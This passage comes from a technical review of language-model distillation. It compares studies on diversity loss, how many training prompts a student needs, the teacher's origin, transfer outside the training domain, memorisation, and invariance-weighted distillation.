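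The size of the gains is uncertain. Each test has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Yang and colleagues describe the scores as estimates from 128 attempts per problem, and such estimates would rarely equal a whole number of problems. Yet seven of the new method's eight pass@16 scores in mathematics do, while none of the corresponding scores for plain on-policy distillation do, so the two sets may not be fully comparable. The entropy measurements provide separate support for the new method. About 57% of the teacher's tokens fell in the lowest range of entropy, compared with 74% for the plain student and 55% for the reweighted one.

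### When fewer, better answers are enough

The lost variety matters more when someone will use several answers. On the science questions, the self-distilled version of Olmo is right 69.1% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 62.0% for the GRPO version. If a program can check 16 attempts and keep a correct one, the GRPO version does better, with 84.0% against 75.5%. Cha and Cho argue that quality often matters more than coverage in instruction following, but someone who wants ideas for a story or several approaches to a proof needs the variety.

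Variety also matters if the student will later be trained with reinforcement learning, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all earn the same reward. In one of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 45% to about 36% during reinforcement learning for a student distilled with reverse KL, but rose from about 40% to about 45% for one distilled with forward KL.

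A developer who is unsure which use will matter can keep the variety in training and reduce it later by sampling at a lower temperature. In the three-token example, a student that matched the teacher would make the mistake 2% of the time at temperature 1 and less than 0.1% of the time at temperature 0.5, and would still use both good tokens equally. Sampling the narrow student at a higher temperature restores some variety but also produces more mistakes. At temperature 2, its neglected good token and the mistake both rise from 1% to about 8%.

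## How many different prompts a student needs

In 2026, researchers reported that training on one mathematics problem can give a student most of the benefit of training on 17,000, that 500 problems work as well as 16,000, and that spreading the same computation over more prompts gives better results. The experiments varied different things, so these findings conflict less than they seem to. Most of the experiments tested students only on reasoning.

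### Training on a single problem

Fu and colleagues trained students on-policy on one prompt, repeated for hundreds of updates. Their main student was a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, and its teacher, JustRL, was the same model after further reinforcement learning. At each update the student wrote 64 answers, either to problems drawn from a set of about 17,000 or all to the same problem.

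Before training, the student averaged 59.1% on three mathematics tests. After 300 updates, it averaged 68.5% when trained on a single problem and 69.8% when trained on the full set. After 1,000 updates, the averages were 68.4% and 72.1%. The single problem had therefore produced 72% of the full set's gain, with no improvement since update 300. The exact size of the final 3.7-point gap is uncertain because each score varied within a range of about three points between updates 300 and 1,000.

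For this pair, Fu and colleagues compared three problems, which the untrained student solved in eight, four and none of eight attempts. All three led to similar gains, even though the student never solved the hardest one in 300 updates. The teacher scores every token, so the student still learns from wrong answers. Training with GRPO on the medium-difficulty problem produced less than half the gain over 1,000 updates, because the student had little left to learn from once nearly all its answers were correct.

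Training on a single prompt also closed 73% of the gap between student and teacher in programming, 66% in following instructions and 64% in tool use. In each case the prompt came from the same subject as the test.

### How state coverage is measured

In 300 updates, one problem produces 19,200 answers, and each can pass through thousands of states. To find out how varied those states were, Fu and colleagues compared them with the states the student visits when it trains on the full set. They worked in four steps:

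1. They took three answers from each of 500 updates of the full-data run, and eight evenly spaced positions in each answer, which gave 12,000 reference states.
2. They ran the teacher on each state and recorded the list of numbers in its final layer at the last token. These lists tend to be alike when the text is alike.
3. They compressed each list to 50 numbers and sorted the states into 200 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points.
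4. They sampled states from another training run, assigned each one to the nearest cluster and counted the clusters reached.

If $c(s)$ is the cluster of state $s$ and $S$ is the set of sampled states, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(S) = \frac{1}{200}\,\big|\{c(s) : s \in S\}\big|.$$

Each run contributed two answers per update, which gave 4,800 states after 300 updates. A fresh sample of 4,800 states from the full-data run covered all 200 clusters.

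The researchers also clustered the problems themselves by meaning, so that they could draw 16 problems either from 16 different clusters or from a single one. The table gives state coverage and accuracy after 300 updates, in percent. These runs scored only the sampled token, so their accuracies differ slightly from those above.

| Training problems | State coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.5 | 66.9 |
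| 4, from different groups | 79.8 | about 70 |
| 16, from one group | about 77 | 69.9 |
| 16, from different groups | 98.9 | 70.9 |
| About 17,000 | 100 | 70.8 |

Sixteen similar problems reached slightly fewer clusters than four different ones, so the number of problems does not predict coverage well. Accuracy was only loosely related to coverage. Going from one problem to 16 similar ones added about 5 points of coverage and 3 points of accuracy. Replacing the similar problems with different ones added 22 points of coverage but only one point of accuracy. Fu and colleagues call this improvement sharp, which is a fair description of the gain in coverage but not in accuracy.

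The measure is also limited because it counts a cluster as reached after a single visit and depends on how many clusters the states are divided into. With 500 clusters, coverage falls to 56.4% for one problem and 90.4% for 16. The states from one problem were also more often unusual, with 17.2% of them lying further from the reference states than 95% of the fresh full-data states did. Most importantly, the reference states all come from training on mathematics. Full coverage therefore means a small set is about as broad as the large mathematics set, which may cover little of what a general assistant has to do.

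High coverage could also be a by-product of successful training, if a student that learns more also writes more varied answers. To test this, the researchers had the untrained student write 64 answers to one problem, then trained it on a fixed set of 1, 4, 16 or all 64 of them. Each run used the same number of updates and repeated the answers to fill each batch. Accuracy rose with the number of distinct answers. With all 64, the student kept improving for about 200 updates and then stopped.

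Fu and colleagues conclude that on-policy distillation is "data-overfed but algorithm-starved". Part of their evidence is the average difference between the teacher's and student's log-probabilities for the student's tokens. This difference fell by 78% to 84% between updates 30 and 300, whether training used 1, 4, 16 or all the problems. But they measured it on each student's own training answers. For the student trained on one problem, the measurement shows that it came closer to its teacher on that problem, but not how closely the two agreed on others.

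### Off-topic and nearly empty prompts

Fu and colleagues also removed the mathematics from the prompts. One student trained on about 193,000 everyday requests from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Only about 0.17% of these requests concerned mathematics. Other students received an almost empty prompt that opened a reasoning trace, with or without a one-line instruction about the subject. All of these students scored within about a point of the student trained on real problems. A prompt that opened and immediately closed the reasoning trace did not work, because the student wrote only short remarks.

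Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Data-Free On-Policy Distillation* that an empty prompt often doesn't work, and explained why it sometimes can. They used the same DeepSeek student and two others, and counted how often each one, while still untrained, responded to an empty prompt by inventing a question and trying to answer it.

| Student | Teacher | Responses that posed a question | Share of full-data gain |
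|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 1.5 billion | Same model after reinforcement learning | 62.0% | 95.6% |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | Three specialists made from the student | 11.8% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Qwen3, 30 billion | 0.1% | 7.4% |

Given an empty prompt, the Qwen3 student typically asked the user for a question, while the DeepSeek student could invent a new problem in each response. The empty prompt therefore gave the DeepSeek student the equivalent of many prompts. Fu and colleagues' result depends on how one model responds to an empty prompt, so a developer can't rely on it with another model.

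Li and colleagues then had the teachers write questions from a short instruction naming the subject and topic. For the DeepSeek student, training on 64 of these questions gave an average of 56.6% on six mathematics tests, compared with 56.4% for 17,000 real problems. For the Qwen3 student, the scores were 49.2% and 47.4%. Eight real problems did almost as well, at 56.3% and 47.7%. These are the best scores reached during each run, so differences of about a point mean little. Training on a single real problem produced 62% of the full gain for the DeepSeek student and 84% for the Qwen3 student.

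### More prompts or more answers to each

In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on-policy on mathematics, keeping the total number of answers fixed while varying the number of prompts. The student reached higher final accuracy when it gave one answer to each of many prompts than when it gave two or eight answers to each of fewer prompts. They conclude that distillation benefits mainly from the diversity of problems.

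That result is compatible with a small pool being enough. Answers to the same prompt tend to call for similar corrections, so averaging them removes less noise from an update. Suppose an update averages $B$ answers, with $n$ answers to each of $B/n$ randomly chosen prompts. Let $\sigma_p^2$ be the variance between the average corrections for different prompts, and $\sigma_a^2$ the variance between answers to one prompt. The variance of the update is then

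$$\frac{n}{B}\left(\sigma_p^2 + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{n}\right) = \frac{n\,\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_a^2}{B}.$$

If the two variances are equal, an update with eight answers per prompt has 4.5 times the variance of one with a single answer per prompt. This would favour using more prompts in each update, even with a pool of only a few hundred. Wang and colleagues did not vary the size of the pool or measure this noise, so the calculation is only a possible explanation. When a student trains on one prompt, the choice of prompt adds no noise, but every update moves the student in the direction that suits that prompt.

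Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, varied the number of problems used in supervised fine-tuning. Qwen3-4B wrote about 64,000 answers in each case, ranging from 128 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems to 4 answers to each of 16,000. The researchers trained on the correct answers. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests, and its column headings give the number of problems times the number of answers per problem.

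| Student | Before | 500 × 128 | 4,000 × 16 | 16,000 × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 28.0 | 27.0 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 43.8 | 44.1 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 38.9 | 39.0 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.1 | 29.0 | 28.8 |

This need not contradict what Wang and colleagues found, because the 128 answers to one problem may not all fall in the same update. If the training software shuffled the texts, as is usual, a batch of 128 would have included answers to roughly 100 different problems even with the smallest pool. The smallest pool was also about 30 times as large as the 16 problems that were enough in Fu and colleagues' experiment, so we would expect flat scores if the students in both experiments needed a similar number of problems.

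Yu and colleagues explain these results by proposing that students mostly learn a way of reasoning, which almost any problem can demonstrate. In their experiments, students trained only on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct answers. Two larger students gained about as much from problems they had already solved in at least seven of eight attempts as from 3,000 random problems. Even training on science questions raised Qwen3-4B-Base's mathematics average from 19.1 to 44.6.

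The wrong answers came from a competent teacher and often contained only a local error, so this is not evidence that bad reasoning is harmless. Most of the students were base models with little practice at answering questions, so part of their gain may come from learning to finish with an answer in the expected form. A habit like this needs few examples, but facts or rules for unusual requests probably need many more.

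### When a small set is the wrong set

A small set of prompts is risky if the developer chooses the wrong ones. In *Beyond Prompt Count*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained students on-policy with up to 22,618 prompts, across many pairs of teacher and student. They confirmed that training on a few prompts can be effective. A Qwen3-4B student, whose teacher was made from the same model by reinforcement learning on mathematics, scored 44.7% on competition problems after training on one prompt and 46.8% after training on 3,840, with the same total number of training answers.

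In a programming pair, however, students trained on different single prompts scored from 50.0% to 61.4%, compared with 53.3% for the untrained student. The number of prompts needed also varied between students. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher, going from one prompt to eight raised a 4-billion-parameter student's score from 36.9% to 42.1%, while a 1.7-billion-parameter student scored about the same with one prompt as with 3,840.

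The best source of prompts depended on the teacher. The table gives scores on mathematics competitions for the same Qwen3-4B student, trained on 48 prompts.

| Teacher trained further on | 48 mathematics problems | 48 programming problems |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 46.5 | 30.9 |
| Programming | 24.8 | 34.1 |

With the programming teacher, training on programming problems led to better mathematics scores than training on mathematics problems. The two teachers' training also differed in other ways, so their subject may not be the whole reason. Li and colleagues got a different result with a mathematics teacher. Training on 1,000 programming problems produced 96% of the gain in mathematics that mathematics problems gave. They used different students, a different teacher and a different number of prompts, and no experiment has yet isolated which of these matters.

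The difficulty of the problems also mattered. The 4-billion-parameter student of the large teacher scored 31.1% on competitions after training on 48 problems from GSM8K, the school mathematics test, and 42.8% after training on 48 harder ones from DeepMath. Answers to the school problems are short, so they provided only 1.2 million tokens of training, compared with 16.6 million from DeepMath. Training longer on the school problems, until the totals roughly matched, did not make up for the states they lacked. It raised the average over mathematics, science and programming tests only from 44.0% to 44.8%, compared with 51.0% for DeepMath. On mathematical text that neither student had trained on, the school problems increased the KL divergence from the teacher by 13.6%, while the DeepMath problems reduced it by 11.2%.

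*Beyond Prompt Count* may also help explain Fu and colleagues' result. With JustRL as the teacher, training on four problems from the DAPO collection worked as well as training on 3,840 from DeepMath. JustRL had been trained on DAPO by reinforcement learning, and the 17,000 problems in Fu and colleagues' experiment also came from DAPO. A student may learn more from each problem the teacher was trained on, and so need fewer of them. This advantage seems to disappear at 1,000 prompts, where Li and colleagues found similar scores with DAPO and two other collections.

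### Prompts on which teacher and student already agree

Adding prompts can't help much if the student and teacher already behave the same way on them. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this in *DeltaPrompts* for models that answer questions about charts and documents. They sampled 16 answers to each question from each model and grouped equivalent final answers. Their measure, $\Delta$, is the reverse KL between the two models' distributions over final answers, rather than over next tokens, and is zero when those distributions match. If the student answers "42" eight times and "40" eight times, and the teacher answers "42" fourteen times and "40" twice, $\Delta$ is about 0.41. In a mixture of 139,000 standard training problems, 69% had a $\Delta$ of zero, although the teacher had 235 billion parameters and the student only 8 billion.

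The researchers then trained students on-policy on equally diverse sets of 500 to 10,000 problems. Training on any 500 problems raised the average score by about 1%. Adding more problems with zero $\Delta$ had almost no further effect, but scores kept rising as they added problems on which the models disagreed.

Fu and colleagues, by contrast, found that a problem the student always solved was as useful as a harder one. A solved problem can still be useful because the loss depends on the probabilities the student assigns to the words leading to the answer, and these can differ from the teacher's even when the final answers match. Comparing single problems can't show whether a thousand more easy ones would help. Both results could hold if any prompt can teach a general style of reasoning but later gains require prompts that expose the student's particular weaknesses.

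Discarding the prompts with zero $\Delta$ leaves a less varied mixture. Its score on a measure of diversity fell from 141.7 to 108.2. Jung and colleagues instead had the teacher write new problems aimed at skills the student lacked. Of these, 57% exposed a disagreement, compared with 31% of the existing ones, and their diversity after filtering was 142.5.

### What the experiments varied

The studies differ in the number of prompts, in who wrote the training answers and in how closely the models were related.

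| Study | Distinct prompts | Answers written by | Teacher | Tests of how many prompts are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 1 to 17,000 | Student | Same family, often the student after more training | Mathematics, programming, instructions, tool use |
| Wang and colleagues | Pool not varied | Student | Same family | Mathematics |
| Yu and colleagues | 500 to 16,000 | Teacher | Qwen3-4B, for students from three families | Mathematics |
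| *Beyond Prompt Count* | 1 to 22,618 | Student | The student after more training, or a larger model | Mathematics, science, programming |
| Li and colleagues | 1 to 17,000 | Student | The student after more training, or a larger model | Mathematics, programming, instructions |
| Jung and colleagues | 500 to 10,000 | Student | Larger model of the same family | Charts and documents |

Students do not consistently need fewer prompts when the teacher is closely related to them. For the Qwen3-4B student, one prompt was nearly enough with a teacher made from that student, but clearly too few with the 30-billion-parameter teacher, which is from the same family but was not made from the student. In Li and colleagues' experiments, however, one prompt kept more of the gain with the larger teacher than with the one made from the student.

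Song and Zheng's survey draws a more useful distinction between the breadth of the inputs, the depth along each answer, and renewal as the student changes. Most of these experiments reduced breadth but left plenty of depth and renewal. A student trained on one problem still wrote 64 long answers at every update, and its answers changed as it learned. Yu and colleagues' texts were fixed, so they had no renewal, but having up to 128 different answers to each problem partly made up for this.

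Training on short labels, as Ghita and colleagues did with headlines, can have the opposite weakness, with plenty of breadth but little depth. Evidence that 16 mathematics problems are enough therefore does not apply to tasks with one-word answers. It also does not apply to self-distillation from a teacher that has seen the solution, where Kim and colleagues found that fewer problems did more harm.

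### Tests outside reasoning

Wang and colleagues tested only mathematics, as did Yu and colleagues when they varied the number of prompts. Jung and colleagues tested reasoning about images. Fu and colleagues tested instruction following and tool use, but only in students trained on those subjects. In a separate experiment with three teachers, they matched the gain from the full set using 16 instruction prompts from different groups.

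Li and colleagues' experiment with SmolLM3 suggests that a student can need many more prompts to learn instruction following than to learn mathematics. The experiment used three teachers, specialised in mathematics, programming and instruction following, and each wrote questions in its own subject. The table gives the number of questions for each subject, in that order, and the student's scores.

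| Questions per subject | Mathematics | Programming | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 15.8 | 41.0 |
| 2, 2, 4 | 23.4 | 19.6 | 45.9 |
| 13, 16, 35 | 22.6 | 20.9 | 47.5 |
| 53, 64, 139 | 23.5 | 21.0 | 47.9 |
| 206, 251, 543 | 23.9 | 21.2 | 48.9 |
| Real data: 1,540, 1,870, 4,048 | 23.0 | 21.7 | 48.8 |
| The teachers themselves | 23.0 | 22.5 | 48.7 |

Training on two mathematics questions was enough for the student to match the mathematics teacher. In instruction following, 4 questions closed 64% of the gap and 139 closed 89%. A careful solution to one mathematics problem can demonstrate habits that apply to many others, but practice at writing exactly three bullet points does little to teach a student to avoid a forbidden word. Fu and colleagues may have needed fewer instruction prompts because they chose prompts that differed from one another, though they also used a different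 student and different tests.

*Beyond Prompt Count* has the most informative test of side effects. The teacher was a Qwen3-4B model trained with reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks, and the student was the same model before that training. IFBench, like IFEval, tests how well a model follows precise instructions.

| 48 training prompts | Mathematics | Programming | IFEval | IFBench | Tool use |
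|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 81.5 | 83.7 | 30.4 | 63.9 |
| Mathematics | 48.3 | 81.9 | 83.9 | 29.0 | 64.3 |
| Instruction following | 41.5 | 68.3 | 78.4 | 42.6 | 53.3 |
| Agent tasks | 43.4 | 78.4 | 83.0 | 26.7 | 62.3 |
| Five subjects | 47.6 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 36.8 | 69.6 |
| The teacher itself | 48.2 | 79.6 | 86.0 | 40.0 | 70.8 |

Training on 48 mathematics problems gave the student all of the teacher's advantage in mathematics, but almost none of its advantage in tool use or on IFBench. A developer who tested only mathematics would have missed this gap. Training on 48 instruction prompts raised the IFBench score by 12 points, but lowered programming by 13 and tool use by nearly 11. Dividing a total of 48 prompts among five subjects avoided most of these losses and gave the student most of the teacher's advantage in tool use. For a general assistant, the range of subjects seems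 to matter more than the number of prompts in each.

The student's IFEval score held steady after mathematics training, so it could still follow instructions it had not practised. This is mildly reassuring about the frozen-prompt effect, but Lin and colleagues tested students by changing the rules of the trained task itself, which IFEval does not do.

### Choosing the prompts

A few dozen varied prompts per subject are a reasonable start for on-policy distillation of reasoning, and several hundred for following instructions. Using a small set saves the work of collecting prompts but not much computation, because the student still has to generate just as many answers. If enough prompts are available, it is better to fill each batch with different prompts and generate one answer to each. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer who can't find more problems can have the teacher generate more answers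 to each existing one.

Elaborate methods of choosing prompts within a subject rarely seem worthwhile. *Beyond Prompt Count* compared eight ways of choosing 8 or 48 mathematics problems, using criteria such as difficulty, length and variety of meaning. Random choice had the highest average score in both cases, at 37.7% and 37.6%, though most differences between methods were under a percentage point. Random choice also needed no computation, while the slowest method took 47.7 hours of processor time to choose 48 problems. For one pair of models, the first update computed from eight random problems pointed in almost the same direction as one computed from all 384 candidates, with an average cosine similarity of 0.971.

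This is consistent with Fu and colleagues' finding that variety helps, because they compared a varied set with a deliberately narrow one. A random draw from a broad collection is usually varied. If the collection is narrow, a random draw won't be varied, and sorting the prompts by meaning and sampling from each group is an easy precaution.

A weak source does not always need to be removed. Dropping GSM8K from a mixed collection before drawing 48 problems changed the average mathematics score from 40.7% to 40.5%. In another test, replacing 4 of 48 GSM8K problems with DeepMath ones raised the score from 33.9% to 40.0%. Training on those four DeepMath problems alone also gave 40.0%, so a few suitable prompts produced most of the gain and the unsuitable ones did little harm.

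Difficulty may be more useful for deciding the order of training. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) reused answers that a teacher wrote during its own reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the student on problems the teacher always solved, then trained it to prefer right answers to wrong ones on problems the teacher solved only sometimes. On average, the student did as well as one trained the usual way, on new answers from the finished teacher.

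If the first set of prompts gives poor results, the developer can often repair the student by training it further on a better set. The programming student that had fallen to 50.0% after training on one unsuitable prompt reached 63.2% after further distillation on 48 others.

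## Whether the teacher's abilities outside the training domain reach the student

A teacher can usually do many things that the distillation prompts never call for. The loss doesn't require the student to learn these abilities, but some students learn them anyway. This happens most reliably when the training text is broad, or when the teacher and student started from the same weights.

### Distillation on broad text

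Developers can distil a model during pretraining, when it learns to predict ordinary text. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, did this with a student of 1.7 billion parameters and 50 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Their loss was

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{LM}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{KD}},$$

where $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss on the actual next token and $L_{\text{KD}}$ is the forward KL from the teacher. They made 24 teachers, which had 0.7 to 8 billion parameters and had trained on 10 to 300 billion tokens from the same collection. With each teacher they tried six values of $\alpha$.

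Their main measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 12 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. They measured it on new FineWeb-Edu pages and on 11 other collections, including news, court judgments, program code and biomedical questions. The table gives the percentage improvement over the same student trained without a teacher. The last column is average accuracy on 15 tests of knowledge and reasoning.

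| Teacher's parameters and training tokens | FineWeb-Edu | Other collections | Accuracy tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion, 50 billion | −0.3 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 1.7 billion, 50 billion | 1.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.7 billion, 300 billion | 3.3 | 7.6 | 4.3 |
| 8 billion, 100 billion | 4.2 | 8.9 | 3.2 |
| 8 billion, 300 billion | 4.0 | 7.2 | 2.8 |

With 23 of the 24 teachers, distillation helped more on the other collections than on FineWeb-Edu. In a separate comparison, an 8-billion-parameter student with a 0.7-billion-parameter teacher became 3.2% worse on FineWeb-Edu and 1.4% better on the rest. The strongest teacher did not produce the best student. Lu and Liu chose the best $\alpha$ separately for each kind of test, which makes distillation look slightly better, but they report the same findings with one $\alpha$ for all tests.

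Some of this pattern also appears without distillation. When Lu and Liu trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model without a teacher, doubling the training text from 50 to 100 billion tokens lowered perplexity by about 7% on FineWeb-Edu and 11% on the other collections. Using a teacher no stronger than the student gave smaller gains than doubling the text, but those gains favoured unfamiliar text more strongly.

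Lu and Liu attribute the ability of small teachers with long training to beat larger ones outside FineWeb-Edu to the broader coverage they gain from seeing more tokens. The breadth of the student's own training text probably matters at least as much. Educational web pages touch on law, medicine, mathematics and programming, so the student learns from its teacher in contexts that resemble many of those in the tests. Most of the test material is therefore rare in training rather than absent, whereas a list of 17,000 mathematics problems has no comparable breadth.

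### Learning patterns without memorising passages

A student could also do well by memorising its training text, which would help little elsewhere. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues tested for this in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026). They fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Pythia teacher on a million web passages. A 1.4-billion-parameter student learned to match the teacher's probabilities on the same passages, while another model of the same size trained on the text directly. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given the first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly.

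The teacher memorised 0.33% of the passages, the model without a teacher 0.17%, and the student 0.07%. The student memorised only 18 of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised but the model without a teacher had not. Nearly all the passages the student memorised were easy ones that both other models had also memorised.

The student also predicted new text better than the model trained without a teacher. Distillation closed about 17% of the gap to the teacher for Pythia, compared with 88% for OLMo-2 and 81% for Qwen3 in the same experiment. The teacher's probabilities also give some weight to plausible tokens that did not occur, so the student has less reason to learn the exact sequence. When the student trained on text the teacher had written, rather than on its probabilities, it memorised 2.7 times as many of the passages that only the teacher had memorised.

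The new text in this experiment came from the same source as the training text. The results therefore show that a student can learn patterns through distillation rather than just memorise passages, but they don't show that those patterns carry over to other subjects.

### When teacher and student share an origin

Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, found transfer between subjects even with narrow prompts. Their main students were DeepSeek reasoning models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, trained on-policy on English mathematics problems. The researchers compared same-origin teachers, made by further training the student's own base model, with cross-origin teachers, made from a different base model. The smaller student's same-origin teachers included JustRL, and its cross-origin teacher was Polaris-7B. The larger student's same-origin teacher was Polaris-7B, and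 its cross-origin teacher was Light-R1-14B.

With a same-origin teacher, both students came close to the teacher's scores on mathematics in English and Chinese, and on chains of problems where each answer feeds into the next. They also approached its score on LiveCodeBench, although they had trained on no programming prompts. Conversely, training on programming or science prompts improved mathematics scores. Light-R1-14B was clearly better at mathematics than Polaris-7B but produced a much weaker student, with almost no gain on the chained problems. With cross-origin teachers, students needed programming prompts to do well at programming.

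The two-weight example suggests how a shared origin could help. Suppose the teacher and the student both start at $(1,1)$, and further training moves the teacher to $(2,1)$. Distillation on inputs of the form $(a,0)$ then moves the student to $(2,1)$, so the two agree on every input. A student that starts at $(1,3)$ instead ends at $(2,3)$. It matches the teacher on every training input, but gives 5 on $(1,1)$ where the teacher gives 3. Even with a shared start, the student would not learn any change that further training made to the teacher's second weight.

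Li and colleagues offer a similar explanation, based on the overlap between the teacher's and student's 16 most likely next tokens. The overlap started higher for same-origin pairs and rose during training, while for cross-origin pairs it stayed flat or fell. They conclude that a same-origin teacher aligns the student's behaviour as a whole. This evidence is correlational, and the teachers also differed in size and training.

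Same-origin teachers passed on weaknesses too. JustRL is worse at science than the student was before training, and training with it lowered the student's score on GPQA, the science test, whether the prompts were about mathematics or science. A developer who combines several teachers therefore can't confine each one's influence to its own subject. In one experiment, JustRL was the teacher for mathematics prompts, and another same-origin teacher, Nemotron, was the teacher for science and instruction following. As JustRL's share of the prompts grew, the student's scores in science, programming and instruction following all fell towards JustRL's. Li and colleagues warn that a teacher's undesirable behaviour can also spread to subjects that nobody is monitoring, even when prompts are divided among different teachers.

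A teacher's origin could matter more than the subject it taught. When the cross-origin Light-R1-14B taught mathematics and the same-origin Polaris-7B taught science and instruction following, adding mathematics prompts made the student worse at mathematics. Polaris-7B is strong at mathematics and evidently taught it through the science and instruction-following prompts.

### Students that match the teacher and fall below their starting point

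Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, present the strongest evidence against broad transfer. They first tested it with a small model trained from scratch on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations. A copy of the model learned problems with 11 to 14 operations by reinforcement learning and then taught the original on the same kind of problem. They measured the share of the teacher's improvement that reached the student,

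$$\frac{s_{\text{student}} - s_{\text{start}}}{s_{\text{teacher}} - s_{\text{start}}},$$

where each $s$ is a model's accuracy. It was 93% to 96% for problems with 11 to 14 operations and 76% to 86% for problems with 15 to 17, which neither model had trained on. Most of the teacher's new ability therefore did carry over, though less completely than inside the training range.

Results with full-sized models were worse. Each student was a Qwen3-8B model, and the first teachers were copies of the same model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems from GSM8K, MATH or DAPO. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the students reached 97.1% of their teachers' scores. On three sets of competition problems, the students scored on average 8.6 points below the original Qwen3-8B, and their teachers scored 11.4 points below it.

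Those averages overstate the general problem, because Wang and colleagues classed a test as in-distribution only if all of these teachers kept more than 97% of the original model's score on it. On every OOD test, therefore, at least one teacher had lost 3% or more of that score. An experiment with Qwen3-32B as the teacher is more convincing, because this teacher was generally better than the student on the competition problems too. The student reached 99.3% of the teacher's score on the easier tests but ended 3.0 points below its own starting score on the harder ones.

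These findings fit those of Li and colleagues better than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Students that shared an origin with their teachers got worse on competition problems when their teachers did, just as Li and colleagues' student followed JustRL in science. Like the cross-origin students in Li and colleagues' study, the student of Qwen3-32B, a separate and larger model, improved on the kind of problem it practised but not on harder ones. The students also started at different levels, as Li and colleagues' DeepSeek students had plenty of room to improve in mathematics, while Qwen3-8B was already strong and had more to lose.

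Wang and colleagues also tested students on tasks that combine two skills they had practised separately, each skill with a suitable teacher. The table gives scores before and after distillation.

| Skills practised | Combined test | Before | After | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming and tool use | Repairing real software | 6.6 | 8.1 | 9.8 |
| Programming and long documents | Questions about long code | 44.0 | 44.0 | 58.0 |

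The second student improved on every test of the separate skills but not when it had to use them together. A student trained on mathematics and long documents improved from 55.4 to 60.6 on one combined test and dropped by about a point on another.

Wang and colleagues repaired the loss in mathematics by drawing 10% of the training prompts from OpenR1, a broader collection, and the other 90% from GSM8K. They kept Qwen3-32B as the teacher. The student beat its starting model on all five mathematics tests, and on the two AIME competitions it matched the teacher's pass@8, at 86.7% and 83.3%. Some of the added problems may resemble the tests, so the result is good evidence that broader coverage repairs the loss, but weaker evidence that ability spreads to problems the prompts leave out.

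They also tried mixing in programming prompts, using the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher for those prompts. For a student trained on GSM8K, this raised the AIME25 score from 60.8% to 67.5%, slightly above the original model's 65.8%, and lowered the GSM8K score by 0.2 points. Only five of eight OOD scores improved, and the 6.7-point gain on AIME25 equals two problems.

### Teaching students to ignore accidental cues

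A student can also fail on new inputs because it has learned a shortcut. In *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, Kannangara and Dutta (2026) studied this in small DeBERTa-v3 and Qwen2.5 students, each of which learned from a larger model of the same family. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model can often get this right by checking whether the sentences share words, but that shortcut often gives the wrong answer on the HANS test. After ordinary distillation, the DeBERTa student scored 82.0% on the training task's own test and 52.3% on HANS, where guessing would give about 50%.

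Kannangara and Dutta propose two causes. The student learns cues that happen to predict the answer in the training data, and the teacher itself relies on such cues for some examples. Their remedy, invariance-weighted distillation, works in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1-mini rewrites each training example several times, changing features such as style, length and word order but not the correct answer. For instance, "The film was absolutely wonderful" becomes "The film was not disappointing at all".
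2. The teacher answers every version. The average disagreement between pairs of its answers is $D_i$ for example $i$.
3. The example gets the weight $w_i = e^{-D_i/\tau}$, rescaled so that the average weight in each batch is 1. A smaller $\tau$ penalises disagreement more heavily.
4. The student trains on all the versions, with its KL divergence from the teacher multiplied by the weight. A separate loss on the correct answers stays unweighted.

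The method had the highest score in 15 of 16 out-of-distribution comparisons. A control used the same rewritten examples but weighted them equally. The table compares the three kinds of distillation. It shows accuracy for HANS and, for the other tests, a score for overlap with the correct answer. SQuAD-v2 tests the question-answering task the students trained on.

| Student and test | Ordinary | Rewritten examples | With weights |
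|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, HANS | 52.3 | 61.0 | 61.5 |
| Qwen, HANS | 51.7 | 52.8 | 55.0 |
| DeBERTa, Natural Questions | 28.2 | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 40.9 | 57.1 | 57.3 |
| DeBERTa, SQuAD-v2 | 70.6 | 51.5 | 51.4 |
| Qwen, SQuAD-v2 | 75.5 | 48.0 | 48.8 |

On the out-of-distribution question-answering tests, the full method gained an average of 14.9 points over ordinary distillation, and the rewritten examples alone account for 14.5 of those points. On the sentence task, they account for 2.6 of 4.3 points. The weights could hardly have had a larger effect at the main setting of $\tau = 1$. For the sentence task, the measure of disagreement can't exceed $\log 2$, so every example gets a weight of at least one half before rescaling.

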